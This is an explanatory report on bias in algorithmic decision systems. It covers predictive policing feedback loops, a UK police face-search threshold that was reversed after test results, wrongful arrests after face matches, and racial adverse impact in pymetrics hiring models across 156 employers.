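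In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. Drug crime suited the test because a national health survey estimates drug use independently of the police. The survey implied that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were concentrated in two largely non-White, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as other areas. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

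Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. Its forecasts for the targeted areas rose further and further above those for the rest of the city. In this feedback loop, the algorithm uses old records to direct patrols, officers record the crimes they find, and the algorithm uses the new records to direct later patrols. Elsewhere, crimes that only a patrol would notice go unrecorded.

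A small difference can grow very large in this way. Suppose 1,000 patrols a month cover two districts, and each patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in district A and an 11% chance in district B. Each month, the police divide their patrols in proportion to the crimes they recorded the month before. If they divided them in proportion to the true crime rates instead, district B would get about 52% of the patrols.

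| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 13 | 242 | 758 | 24 | 83 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |
| 37 | 31 | 969 | 3 | 107 |

After three years, district B gets 97% of the patrols and the records show about 34 times as much crime there. Every record is accurate and no officer has acted unfairly, but anyone reading the totals would conclude that district B is far more dangerous.

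Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved mathematically that if a system learns only from crimes found by patrols, and two districts have crime rates of 10% and 11%, the second district eventually gets all the patrols. If the rates are equal, the final split depends on the starting records and on chance, so the system never learns that the districts are alike. In a simulation using the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents, the busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share rose to 100%.

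Under their correction, the police randomly drop some of the crimes that patrols find in each district before updating the forecast. The percentage they drop equals the district's share of patrols. In month 13 of the example, they would drop 76% of district B's records and 24% of district A's, leaving about 20 crimes in B and 18 in A, close to the true ratio of 11 to 10. Giving each record less weight where there are more patrols has a similar effect and wastes less data.

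The correction worked in the Oakland simulations, and it could be applied to PredPol's inputs without changing the software. But it assumes patrols find crimes in proportion to the true crime rate. If officers in one district make arrests for things that officers in another ignore, the corrected figures will still be wrong. The correction also requires police to know which records came from patrols and which came from residents' calls.

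PredPol objected that the Oakland study did not match how police forces used its product. The company told Mic, in *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it did not forecast drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. This is reasonable, since a victim may report a stolen car whether or not a patrol is nearby. But Ensign and colleagues found that adding crimes reported by residents weakens the feedback loop without removing it. Residents may also differ in how willing they are to call the police.

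PredPol's founders later studied its use in Los Angeles and said that the overall arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose where to patrol, according to The Markup (2021). This suggests that the software was no worse than existing practice. It does not show that either was unbiased, because human analysts often work from the same police records.

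### Comparison with human judges

A biased score may still be better than the decisions it replaces. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using bail decisions in New York City. They trained a model on defendants whom judges had released, using information available at the bail hearing except race. Under state law, judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would miss court, so the model mainly predicted missed court dates, which the study counts as crimes.

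Comparing the model with the judges was difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, and judges might have noticed signs of danger missing from the data. To address this, the researchers used the fact that cases reach judges almost at random and some judges are stricter than others. They took defendants whom lenient judges had released, and whose later behaviour was therefore known, and had the model choose the riskiest to jail. They then compared its choices with the extra people jailed by stricter judges, who saw similar defendants. The model needed to jail fewer people for the same reduction in crime.

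In a simulation of the whole system, following the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people before trial, or reduce pretrial jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Either gain was possible while also reducing racial disparities in jailing.

Later research also found errors by judges. The economist Ashesh Rambachan studied 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City and concluded that at least 32% of the judges made decisions inconsistent with the best use of the information they had, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Algorithms do not always predict better than people, however. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated an earlier experiment in which ordinary people predicted reoffending as accurately as an algorithm, and got almost the same result. In three other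 datasets the algorithms did better, especially when people were not told after each prediction whether they were right.

The bail study provides good evidence that judges make avoidable errors, but its largest figures come from a simulation. The simulation had to use the records of released defendants to estimate how similar defendants who were jailed would have behaved. It also assumed that judges would follow the model's recommendations, but judges can overrule a score, and may do so more often for some defendants than for others.

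*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about imaginary defendants, sometimes with an estimate of their risk. The estimate reduced the probability of jail for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4%, but raised it for relatively poor ones from 45.8% to 61.2%. A court that wants the gains from the bail study therefore needs to measure how judges use the score as well as its accuracy.

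Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, propose a test for both judges and algorithms that compares how they treat people from different groups who pose a similar risk, whether or not anyone considered race. It avoids a common mistake in studies of discrimination, adjusting for factors irrelevant to the decision's purpose, which hides unjustified gaps. The method still needs an estimate of risk, and if that estimate is based on arrests, skewed records remain a problem.

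### Use in 2025 and 2026

PredPol, which had renamed itself Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023, but police still use forecasting. In July 2026, R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* described predictive policing as "among the most debated, and most frequently misunderstood" police strategies. Police have a reason to forecast crime because it is not randomly distributed. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover forecasts about places.

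US police are also adopting AI for other work, such as drafting reports and analysing evidence. Watford (2026), in *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind*, reports that police use of AI is growing faster than the rules for it. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform*, is more hopeful and argues that technology can make policing, prosecutions and jails fairer and more effective.

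Some newer systems pick out individual drivers. In *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, Laperruque (2026) writes that the US Border Patrol uses AI to search records from automated licence plate readers and flag vehicles whose movements look suspicious. He objects to using the software's output as grounds for a stop, which he says should be based on evidence of wrongdoing. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that Border Patrol units also analyse people's financial activity and pass the results to local police. The police then stop drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime, according to an extract on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page.

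These systems could develop the same feedback loop as place-based forecasts. Officers discover contraband only in the cars they stop, so a model trained on the results would learn little about the drivers it never flagged. Stopping a small random sample of other cars would provide a fair comparison, but it would mean stopping people for no reason. A less intrusive check is to compare how often searches of each racial group's cars turn up contraband. If the rate is much lower for one group, the system is probably flagging that group on weaker evidence.

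## Police face searches in the United Kingdom

British police use face recognition software to identify unknown people in images from sources such as CCTV, phones, doorbell cameras and social media. The software compares each image with police custody photographs and returns the most similar ones. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the national system was more likely to suggest the wrong person when the image showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. They adopted a fix but dropped it the next month.

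The custody photographs are stored in the Police National Database, which police forces across the UK use to share intelligence. It opened in 2011 and added face searches in 2013. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, buys the software. Police run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million images, according to the ministry's *Summary* (2025) of the system's latest test.

Police call this retrospective facial recognition because it takes place after the event. They also use live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by for wanted people. As of March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used the live version, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. A third version lets an officer check who someone is by photographing them with a phone.

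### How a search produces candidates

An operator submits a picture of the unknown person, called the probe image. The software finds the face, reduces its features to a set of numbers and compares these with the numbers stored for each photograph in the database. Each comparison produces a similarity score. Two settings limit the results the operator sees. One sets the maximum number of candidates, and the other sets the threshold, which is the lowest score a candidate can have.

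Suppose a probe image scores 0.86 against one person, 0.81 against a second and 0.74 against a third. With a threshold of 0.8 the operator sees two candidates, at least one of whom is the wrong person, and with a threshold of 0.9 the operator sees none. A score of 0.86 does not mean an 86% chance that the faces belong to the same person, and the same score can mean something different in another company's product.

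If the person in the probe image has never been in custody, every candidate is wrong. Without a threshold, the software would still return the nearest faces. This doesn't harm the person in the probe image, but people in the database may become suspects because they resemble someone else. Most candidates share the sex and ethnicity of the person in the probe image, so a search for a Black woman mainly puts other Black women at risk.

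### Earlier tests of face recognition

Unequal error rates in face software were well known by the time British police chiefs received their warning. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, and found that the programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Although classifying a face is a different task from identifying its owner, the study prompted the US standards agency, NIST, to start testing face recognition for demographic differences in late 2019, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

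NIST's later results show improvement in software from Cognitec, the German company that supplies the Police National Database. The group with the most errors was West African women aged 65 and over. Their false match rate fell from 1.9% with a 2018 version to 0.5% with one submitted in 2024.

Even in the most accurate system as of March 2025, the false positive rate for West African women over 65 was 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. The figure comes from the Federation of American Scientists, as reported in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software. Both rates could still be tiny, so the ratio alone cannot show how many people a police force will wrongly match.

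### The test of the police software

The National Physical Laboratory tested the police software with 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. Photographers took custody-style portraits of them and more casual pictures indoors and outdoors, and the volunteers also took selfies. The laboratory then searched for them among about 180,000 photographs, nearly all real custody images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men.

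In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the volunteer. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of these searches, so it could find people in the database almost every time, whatever their ethnicity. It also never mistook either of a pair of identical twins for the other.

The differences appeared in another 3,914 searches, in which the laboratory left the volunteer's photograph out of the database. The table shows how often the software found the right person when their photograph was in the database, and how often it returned someone else when the photograph was missing.

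| Threshold | Right person found: everyone | Right person found: Black subjects | False match: everyone | False match: White subjects | False match: Asian subjects | False match: Black subjects | False match: Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 99.2% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
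| 0.85 | 97.4% | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 86.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The false positive rate also differed by age. At a threshold of 0.8, it was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

The software's false match rate was 4.0% for Asian faces and 0.04% for White faces. The gap is not in doubt, since chance would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand tests. Critics often say that the software is 100 times more likely to return a false match for an Asian face than for a White one, but the true ratio could be much smaller or larger. The White figure has a standard error as large as the figure itself and probably reflects a single false match in about 1,600 searches.

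### What a higher threshold costs

Raising the threshold removes false matches, but it also removes correct ones that score below the new limit. At 0.8, the software misses 8 in every 1,000 Black people who are in the database and returns a false match for 55 in every 1,000 who are not. At 0.9, it returns no false matches for Black people but misses 131 in every 1,000 who are in the database. For White people, the same change removes less than one false match per 1,000 searches for people not in the database, and raises the number missed from 13 to 87 per 1,000 searches for people who are.

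A false match can send police to an innocent person's home, while a missed match can leave a burglary or a rape unsolved. The stricter setting has its own racial gap. A missed match might benefit a Black suspect but would not benefit a victim.

The police could also have set the threshold at 0.85, where the software still found 97.4% of the people who were present and the differences in false positive rates were not statistically significant. On these figures, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 would remove most of the false matches and lose fewer than two in every hundred correct ones.

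Police searches are harder than the laboratory's. The test photographs were in focus and generally of good quality, although most were taken in uncontrolled lighting. A blurred CCTV image may score lower even against a photograph of the right person, and the laboratory says that forces may need to adjust the threshold to suit their image quality.

The real database is also about 100 times larger, which gives each search more opportunities for a coincidental match. If every comparison had the same independent chance q of producing a false match, the false positive rate in a database of N images would be:

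false positive rate = 1 − (1 − q)^N

On that assumption, a false positive rate of 0.2% in a search of 180,000 images would rise to about 19% in a search of 19 million. This is only a rough estimate, because real comparisons are not independent, the police database has a different mix of people from the test, and some software may adjust its scores for the size of the database. Still, the laboratory's false positive rates probably understate those in a full national search.

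The laboratory also estimated who would wrongly appear as the top match when the person police were searching for was not in the database, assuming that police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would make up 9% of these wrong matches, although they accounted for only about 1% of arrests in the data. Asian men would make up 27%, compared with 7% of arrests, and White men 29%, compared with 69% of arrests.

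If police instead searched for every group equally often, Black women's share of these false matches would rise to 37%. The laboratory notes that the choice of people to search for can therefore affect the result more than the software's bias. Even software with equal error rates would put more innocent people at risk in the groups police search for most. In South Wales, people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those officers chose for face checks by phone in 2025, but about 7% of the population, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Population is a crude benchmark for police work, but a gap this large needs an explanation.

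### The fix that lasted a month

The Home Office had earlier signs of bias. It updated the search algorithm in 2021, and its tests the following year found that the new version returned seven times as many correct matches, but also more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups. In winter 2023 the department commissioned independent testing.

The results reached police chiefs in September 2024. Wilding and Boffey describe what followed in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, using internal documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policing across the UK. The council ordered the threshold raised to a level that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit",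 and the council reversed the decision the following month.

The importance of the three-quarters fall in leads depends on how many of the lost leads were correct. Suppose the higher threshold was 0.9 and real searches performed as they did in the laboratory, with no false matches and 92% of the people in the database found. A 14% match rate would then mean that only about 15 of every 100 searches were for someone in the database. The lower threshold could therefore have produced at most 15 correct results per 100 searches, and at least 41 of its 56 results would have contained only the wrong people.

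That conclusion could change if poor CCTV images often score below 0.9 against the right person, because the stricter setting may then have hidden many good leads, as the forces believed. Police could have tested this by sampling searches from before the change and checking how many of the candidates the stricter setting would have removed were the person in the picture. The number of leads alone does not settle the question, because it includes wrong leads.

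Neither the Home Office nor the council would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use after the reversal. The Home Office says the software finds the right person in "over 99%" of searches at the setting police use. In the laboratory's published test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the racial gap in false matches is large.

The public learned of the bias on 4 December 2025, when the Home Office published the laboratory's report. The police chiefs had known for more than a year, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had found out only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with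 the Home Office and police.

Officials pushed police to search more during that period. In 2025 the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to check an investigation's images against the available databases before closing it, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

The software was also old. Cognitec released the version in the national database in 2020 and has since updated it several times, completely replacing the part that finds faces in a picture. The company told Biometric Update that the updates improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. The NIST figures are consistent with this, although they come from a different line of Cognitec's algorithms. An upgrade might therefore have reduced false matches while losing fewer correct ones than a higher threshold did. Police in New South Wales, Australia, had a similar problem,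 and in 2025 stopped using a Cognitec algorithm they had licensed in 2011 and never updated.

### Human review and wrongful arrests

The Home Office's main defence is that the software makes no decisions. Police must treat its results as intelligence that suggests where to look, not as evidence. A trained operator compares the faces, then an investigating officer checks the match and looks for other evidence before acting. In response to the test, police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the inspectorate to examine how forces use the system. The department also points out that face searches can identify missing or dead people when other methods would fail.

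Police documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025. These records could miss wrongful arrests, because a force that does not record its use of a face search cannot trace an arrest back to it. Nobody knows how many people police had questioned after false matches. The elected police and crime commissioners who oversee forces said that the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design".

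Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, rejected the practical case for the lower threshold. "Convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights," he told Wilding and Boffey, adding that wrong matches also waste police time. The forces would reply that investigations with no leads waste time too. Weighing these two claims requires the missing figures on correct and incorrect matches.

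On 8 January 2026, police wrongly arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer of South Asian heritage, at his parents' home in Southampton. The national software had matched him to CCTV of a burglar in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. Police held him for nearly 10 hours, although he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that he thought the burglar looked about ten years younger, with lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard.

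Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. The force said that officers had made their own visual assessment after the software returned the match. That defence undermines the wider case for human review, because the officers' review failed to catch the error. An officer who looks at a face the software has already picked out is not identifying the suspect independently. The task is also difficult because the software selects the people who are easiest to confuse with the suspect.

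One arrest cannot show that the algorithm's racial bias caused it, because the software can return a wrong match for anyone. The force accepted that bias in the software might have led to Choudhury's arrest, but one of its officers saw no need to refer the case for wider learning because a review of the technology was already under way. Choudhury is now seeking damages for false imprisonment and for breaches of data protection, human rights and equality law, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*. In January 2026 South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom officers had wrongly arrested after a face match and held for 13 hours.

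Choudhury's photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. Police have now taken a second photograph of him. Past police decisions affect who appears in future searches, much as patrol records affect predictive policing. If police arrest members of one group more often, rightly or wrongly, more people in that group will be exposed to false matches. William Webster, the official who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, had warned in December 2024 about police keeping and using images of people they never charged.

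The inspectorate, HMICFRS, published its findings on 11 November 2026. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to the report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's coverage. Some acted on a match without making enough further enquiries. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the software that they took inappropriate action.

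Inspectors also found that users had submitted pictures that were blurred or contained several faces, and that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted. The algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. These findings weaken the Home Office's argument, which relied on staff to follow their training and compensate for the bias. They do not show that most officers misuse the system. Ben Russell, the police lead on face recognition, welcomed the inspectors' acknowledgement of its "exciting possibilities".

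Police made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's account of the inspection. Earlier, 56% of searches had returned a possible match at the original threshold and 14% at the stricter one. The figures may not cover exactly the same searches, but the 74% share makes it unlikely that forces had gone back to the stricter setting.

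### A replacement algorithm and a new watchdog

The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from another company, Idemia, for a new national face-matching service. The National Physical Laboratory tested it with a method and dataset similar to those used for Cognitec. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that, at some settings, the algorithm can be highly accurate with no significant variation between demographic groups. The summary gives no error rates but says officials will use the test to recommend settings and will monitor the results in use.

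The words "at some settings" matter because the old software also had settings that reduced the bias, and police chiefs abandoned one of them. In March 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights sent the Home Secretary a letter, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), asking whether police would have to keep the new algorithm within its unbiased settings. The committee also asked whether forces were still using the old software, and how the Home Office counted wrongful arrests that followed a false match.

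Whether a test finds significant variation also depends on its size. At a threshold of 0.85, the old software's false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White women, but with 401 volunteers the laboratory could not rule out chance. In a year of nearly 300,000 searches, a gap that size could affect many people. The new service will need checks on actual searches, with each force recording which candidate matches were wrong.

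The replacement algorithm has also taken longer than planned. In December 2025 the Home Office expected it to be in operation in 2026, but its announcement *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, says that forces will be able to introduce it from 2027. The announcement calls the algorithm "without bias", a stronger claim than the department made in its own summary of the test.

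On the same day, the government announced an independent watchdog for police use of face recognition and similar technology. It will advise on standards, and in extreme cases could ask a court to stop a force from using a system. The government also plans to introduce a legal code of practice and require independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the watchdog will combine and expand the work of existing oversight bodies, and the new rules will cover other public bodies as well as the police.

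Existing oversight has had some effect. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) describes its audits of several forces and notes that Essex Police had paused live face recognition before its audit, after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias. But in August 2026 the ICO judged that compliance across forces "remains inconsistent overall", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The ICO asked for clearer senior responsibility, better training and better records. The inspectorate concluded that the law had not kept up with the technology. Liberty (2026), a human rights organisation, argues that the police's lobbying for a system they knew to be biased shows why they cannot be left to "mark their own homework".

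In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, 2026), Webster welcomed the plans but asked who would judge whether a technology works and is acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. As of mid-November 2026, the government had not yet put the necessary Police Reform Bill before Parliament. The bill's provisions on disclosure will matter as much as the watchdog's power to go to court. Even with that power, a regulator could not have challenged the 2024 return to the lower threshold on grounds of bias if, like the ICO, it had never seen the test results.

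## A hiring test used by 156 employers

Outsiders rarely see how hiring software treats applicants, because vendors and employers keep the results private. The vendor pymetrics, whose games compare applicants with an employer's current staff, however, gave Bommasani and colleagues the records of 4,197,168 applications that its models screened between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications came from 3,372,132 people and covered 1,746 positions at 156 employers, about half of which had annual revenues above $5 billion. The models passed the four-fifths rule for every racial group across all positions combined, but many failed it for individual positions.

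### Games in place of résumés

Amazon had already discovered the risk of training a hiring program on past applications. In 2014 its engineers began building an experimental program to rate résumés, and trained it on ten years of applications, most of them from men. The program learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". The engineers corrected how it treated particular words but could not rule out that it would discriminate in other ways, and Amazon abandoned the project, as Reuters reported in 2018.

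The models learned from past hiring, because each employer chose current staff as the examples of success. This was true even though a record of someone playing a game contains no names, clubs or colleges. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company long marketed its games as more objective than résumé screening.

Positions received an average of 2,404 applications, too many for hiring managers to read. The models marked 41.8% of applications "do not recommend", and Bommasani and colleagues treat that mark as a rejection.

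Pymetrics tried to remove bias before it put a model into use. In a white paper, the company said it would "proactively debias each of our algorithms" to comply with federal rules (pymetrics, 2023). Its staff calculated a model's selection rate for each group and divided the lowest rate by the highest. If the ratio was below four-fifths, they retrained the model and repeated the process until a version passed.

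Researchers at Northeastern University audited this procedure in summer 2020, mainly to check whether the company's code did what its documents described, according to *Algorithm Audits*, a summary of the work. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, reports that pymetrics had constrained all seven of the inspected models during training to avoid adverse impact, as the company had said. Pymetrics paid for the study, and four of the paper's eight authors worked there.

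### Results position by position

Researchers at pymetrics had also published selection rates for all the applications combined, and found no adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from the combined data. They then applied the four-fifths rule and their significance test to each position separately, excluding positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had given their race.

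| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

Among several hundred tests, some gaps can appear by chance. The correction allows for this by setting a stricter standard for significance, so that on average no more than about 5% of the significant results are false alarms. The lower figures are therefore safer, but the longer, uncorrected list may matter just as much to a regulator, who can investigate a single employer.

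Black applicants sent 39,986 applications, 25.87% of their total, to the 82 positions that remained after the correction. Of all Black applicants, 30.70% applied to at least one of these positions. Some accounts confuse the two percentages, including Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers themselves, which gives 26% as the share of Black applicants affected.

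If the 82 positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of those 39,986 applications would have received a recommendation. Most of the applications might therefore have had the same result, but the average gap was about 29 percentage points, so these positions generally fell well short of the four-fifths threshold. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 recommendations out of 115,317 applications.

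Before the correction, adverse impact on Black applicants was more common in computing and mathematical positions (15 of 48) than in sales positions (5 of 64). Gaps between the sexes were rare. After the correction, 1.75% of positions had an adverse impact on women and 0.10% on men. Black women had fared worse than Black men with the British police software, but not with this test, where 8.5% of positions had an adverse impact on Black women and 9.7% on Black men.

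It isn't clear why models that passed the company's checks failed in use. One possible reason is distribution shift, if the people whose results pymetrics used for the check differed from those who later applied for a particular job. Some models may also have passed by chance. Suppose a vendor checks a model on 100 Black and 100 White people, and its true selection rates are 37.5% and 50%, a ratio of 0.75. The model will still reach 0.8 in about a third of such checks, and the vendor can try again each time it retrains the model.

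In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths" Rule*, Raghavan and Kim (2026) also warn that using such ratios as a goal while building a model affects developers' incentives and lets them game the measure. They recommend combining several measures, because a developer has more information about a model than an investigator who sees only its results.

### How pooling hides a gap

Opposite gaps in two positions can cancel out. Suppose an employer uses one model for job A and another for job B, and 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each.

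| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50 ÷ 70 = 0.71 |
| Job B | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 50 ÷ 70 = 0.71 |
| Both jobs | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 60 ÷ 60 = 1.00 |

The pooled selection rates are equal, but both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, and each gap is statistically significant (z is about 2.9). The higher selection rate for White applicants in job B does not help a White applicant for job A.

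Exact cancellation probably explains little of the pymetrics result, because very few positions had an adverse impact on White applicants. Pooling jobs can also hide a gap by diluting it. Suppose that ten jobs each attract 100 Black and 100 White applicants. For nine of the jobs, the test recommends 60 applicants from each group, and for the tenth it recommends 30 Black applicants and 60 White ones. The tenth job has a ratio of 0.5, but the pooled rates are 57% and 60%, which gives a ratio of 0.95, well above the 0.8 threshold for adverse impact.

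Pooling jobs can even reverse the direction of a gap if the groups apply for different jobs. Suppose the model for job C recommends 80% of White applicants and 60% of Black applicants, while the model for job D recommends 40% and 30%. For both jobs, the Black rate is 0.75 times the White rate. If 90 of 100 Black applicants choose job C, 90 of 100 White applicants choose job D, and the rest choose the other job, the models will recommend 57 Black applicants and 44 White ones. Anyone who saw only these totals would think the software favoured Black applicants.

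Sorting the pymetrics positions into broad occupations still hid most of the gaps. Only architecture and engineering, which contained very few positions, had ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

The federal guidelines were written to find discrimination by a single employer, and they call for a separate analysis of each job. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a vendor serving many employers should meet the same standard. This seems right, since people apply for particular jobs and no employer hires from pooled results. But official guidance on New York City's audit law appears to tell auditors to merge a vendor's data from different employers.

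### Repeated rejection by one vendor's models

If several employers use the same vendor, someone who applies to all of them may get very similar judgements rather than the separate ones they expect. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop.

At pymetrics, 42 models served more than one employer, so an applicant could get the same score twice while believing that two companies had assessed them separately. This affected few applicants, and more often different models scored an applicant using the same information. Every position included the same twelve games, and the company stored each applicant's results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days.

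Suppose two employers each recommend half of their applicants. If their decisions are independent, 25% of the people who apply to both will be rejected by both. If they use the same model, 50% will be. Similar models will produce a figure in between.

Among people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. Among those who applied to ten, 4% were recommended for none. Bommasani and colleagues compared these rates with those expected if each position's rejection rate stayed the same but rejections were independent across positions. The actual rate was higher for every number of applications. As a rough guide, if four positions each had a 41.8% rejection rate and rejections were independent, about 3% of people who applied to all four would be rejected from all of them.

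The 4% figure for ten applications attracted attention, but only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them is about 21 people. About 84% of applicants applied just once.

To see whether repeated rejection also occurs without a shared vendor, the researchers used data from the earlier experiment, which sent 83,000 made-up applications to large US firms. They treated applications with the same name and personal characteristics as coming from one person. The share of these people ignored by every firm was almost exactly what would be expected if the firms decided independently (p = 0.69). They concluded that the excess rejections at pymetrics may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

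This comparison has a serious weakness. The experiment used applications designed to be equally appealing, but real applicants differ in ability, so even employers who judge separately will tend to reject the same weak candidates. Suppose half of all applicants are strong and have an 80% chance of being accepted by each employer, and the other half are weak and have a 20% chance. Each employer accepts 50% of applicants, so the researchers' method would predict that four employers all reject the same person about 6% of the time. The true figure would be about 21%, even if the employers shared no software.

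Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality and that this affects their finding on repeated rejection. The pymetrics models clearly agreed with one another more often than they would by chance. It is unknown how much of that agreement came from the shared vendor and how much from real differences between applicants.

The researchers also tested how much applying more widely would help people escape repeated rejection. Because a model always produces the same output for the same input, pymetrics could run a sample of 939 applicants through 495 models, most of which had never assessed them. At least 52 models recommended each applicant. Since people don't apply for every job, the researchers also simulated applicants who applied only to positions connected to their original choices by shared applicants. These applicants needed 25 applications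 to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

### Objections to blaming shared algorithms

Kathleen Creel, one of the study's authors, has made a moral case against monoculture. She argues that people whom a single algorithm shuts out everywhere could reasonably reject the system if a cheap, workable alternative would shut out fewer of them. She would prefer that each firm add some randomness to its screening. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine this and similar arguments in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* and conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose.

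Their main reply is that changing the software does not change the number of jobs. Suppose two firms each want to hire one of three candidates, and both use the same algorithm, which ranks them A, B, C. The first firm hires A. The second can't hire A, so it hires B, whom the first firm rejected. One person is left without a job, as would happen if the firms used different algorithms.

Separate algorithms can also exclude people for no good reason. If one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, the firms will hire A and C, and B will have no job despite coming second on both lists.

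Hedden and Raghavan apply similar reasoning to race. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, a single shared algorithm will shut out one group, while a mixture may hire someone from each. If no algorithm is that extreme, a single one can't shut out a whole group, but several different ones together might. Which situation is more realistic is an empirical question about the algorithms.

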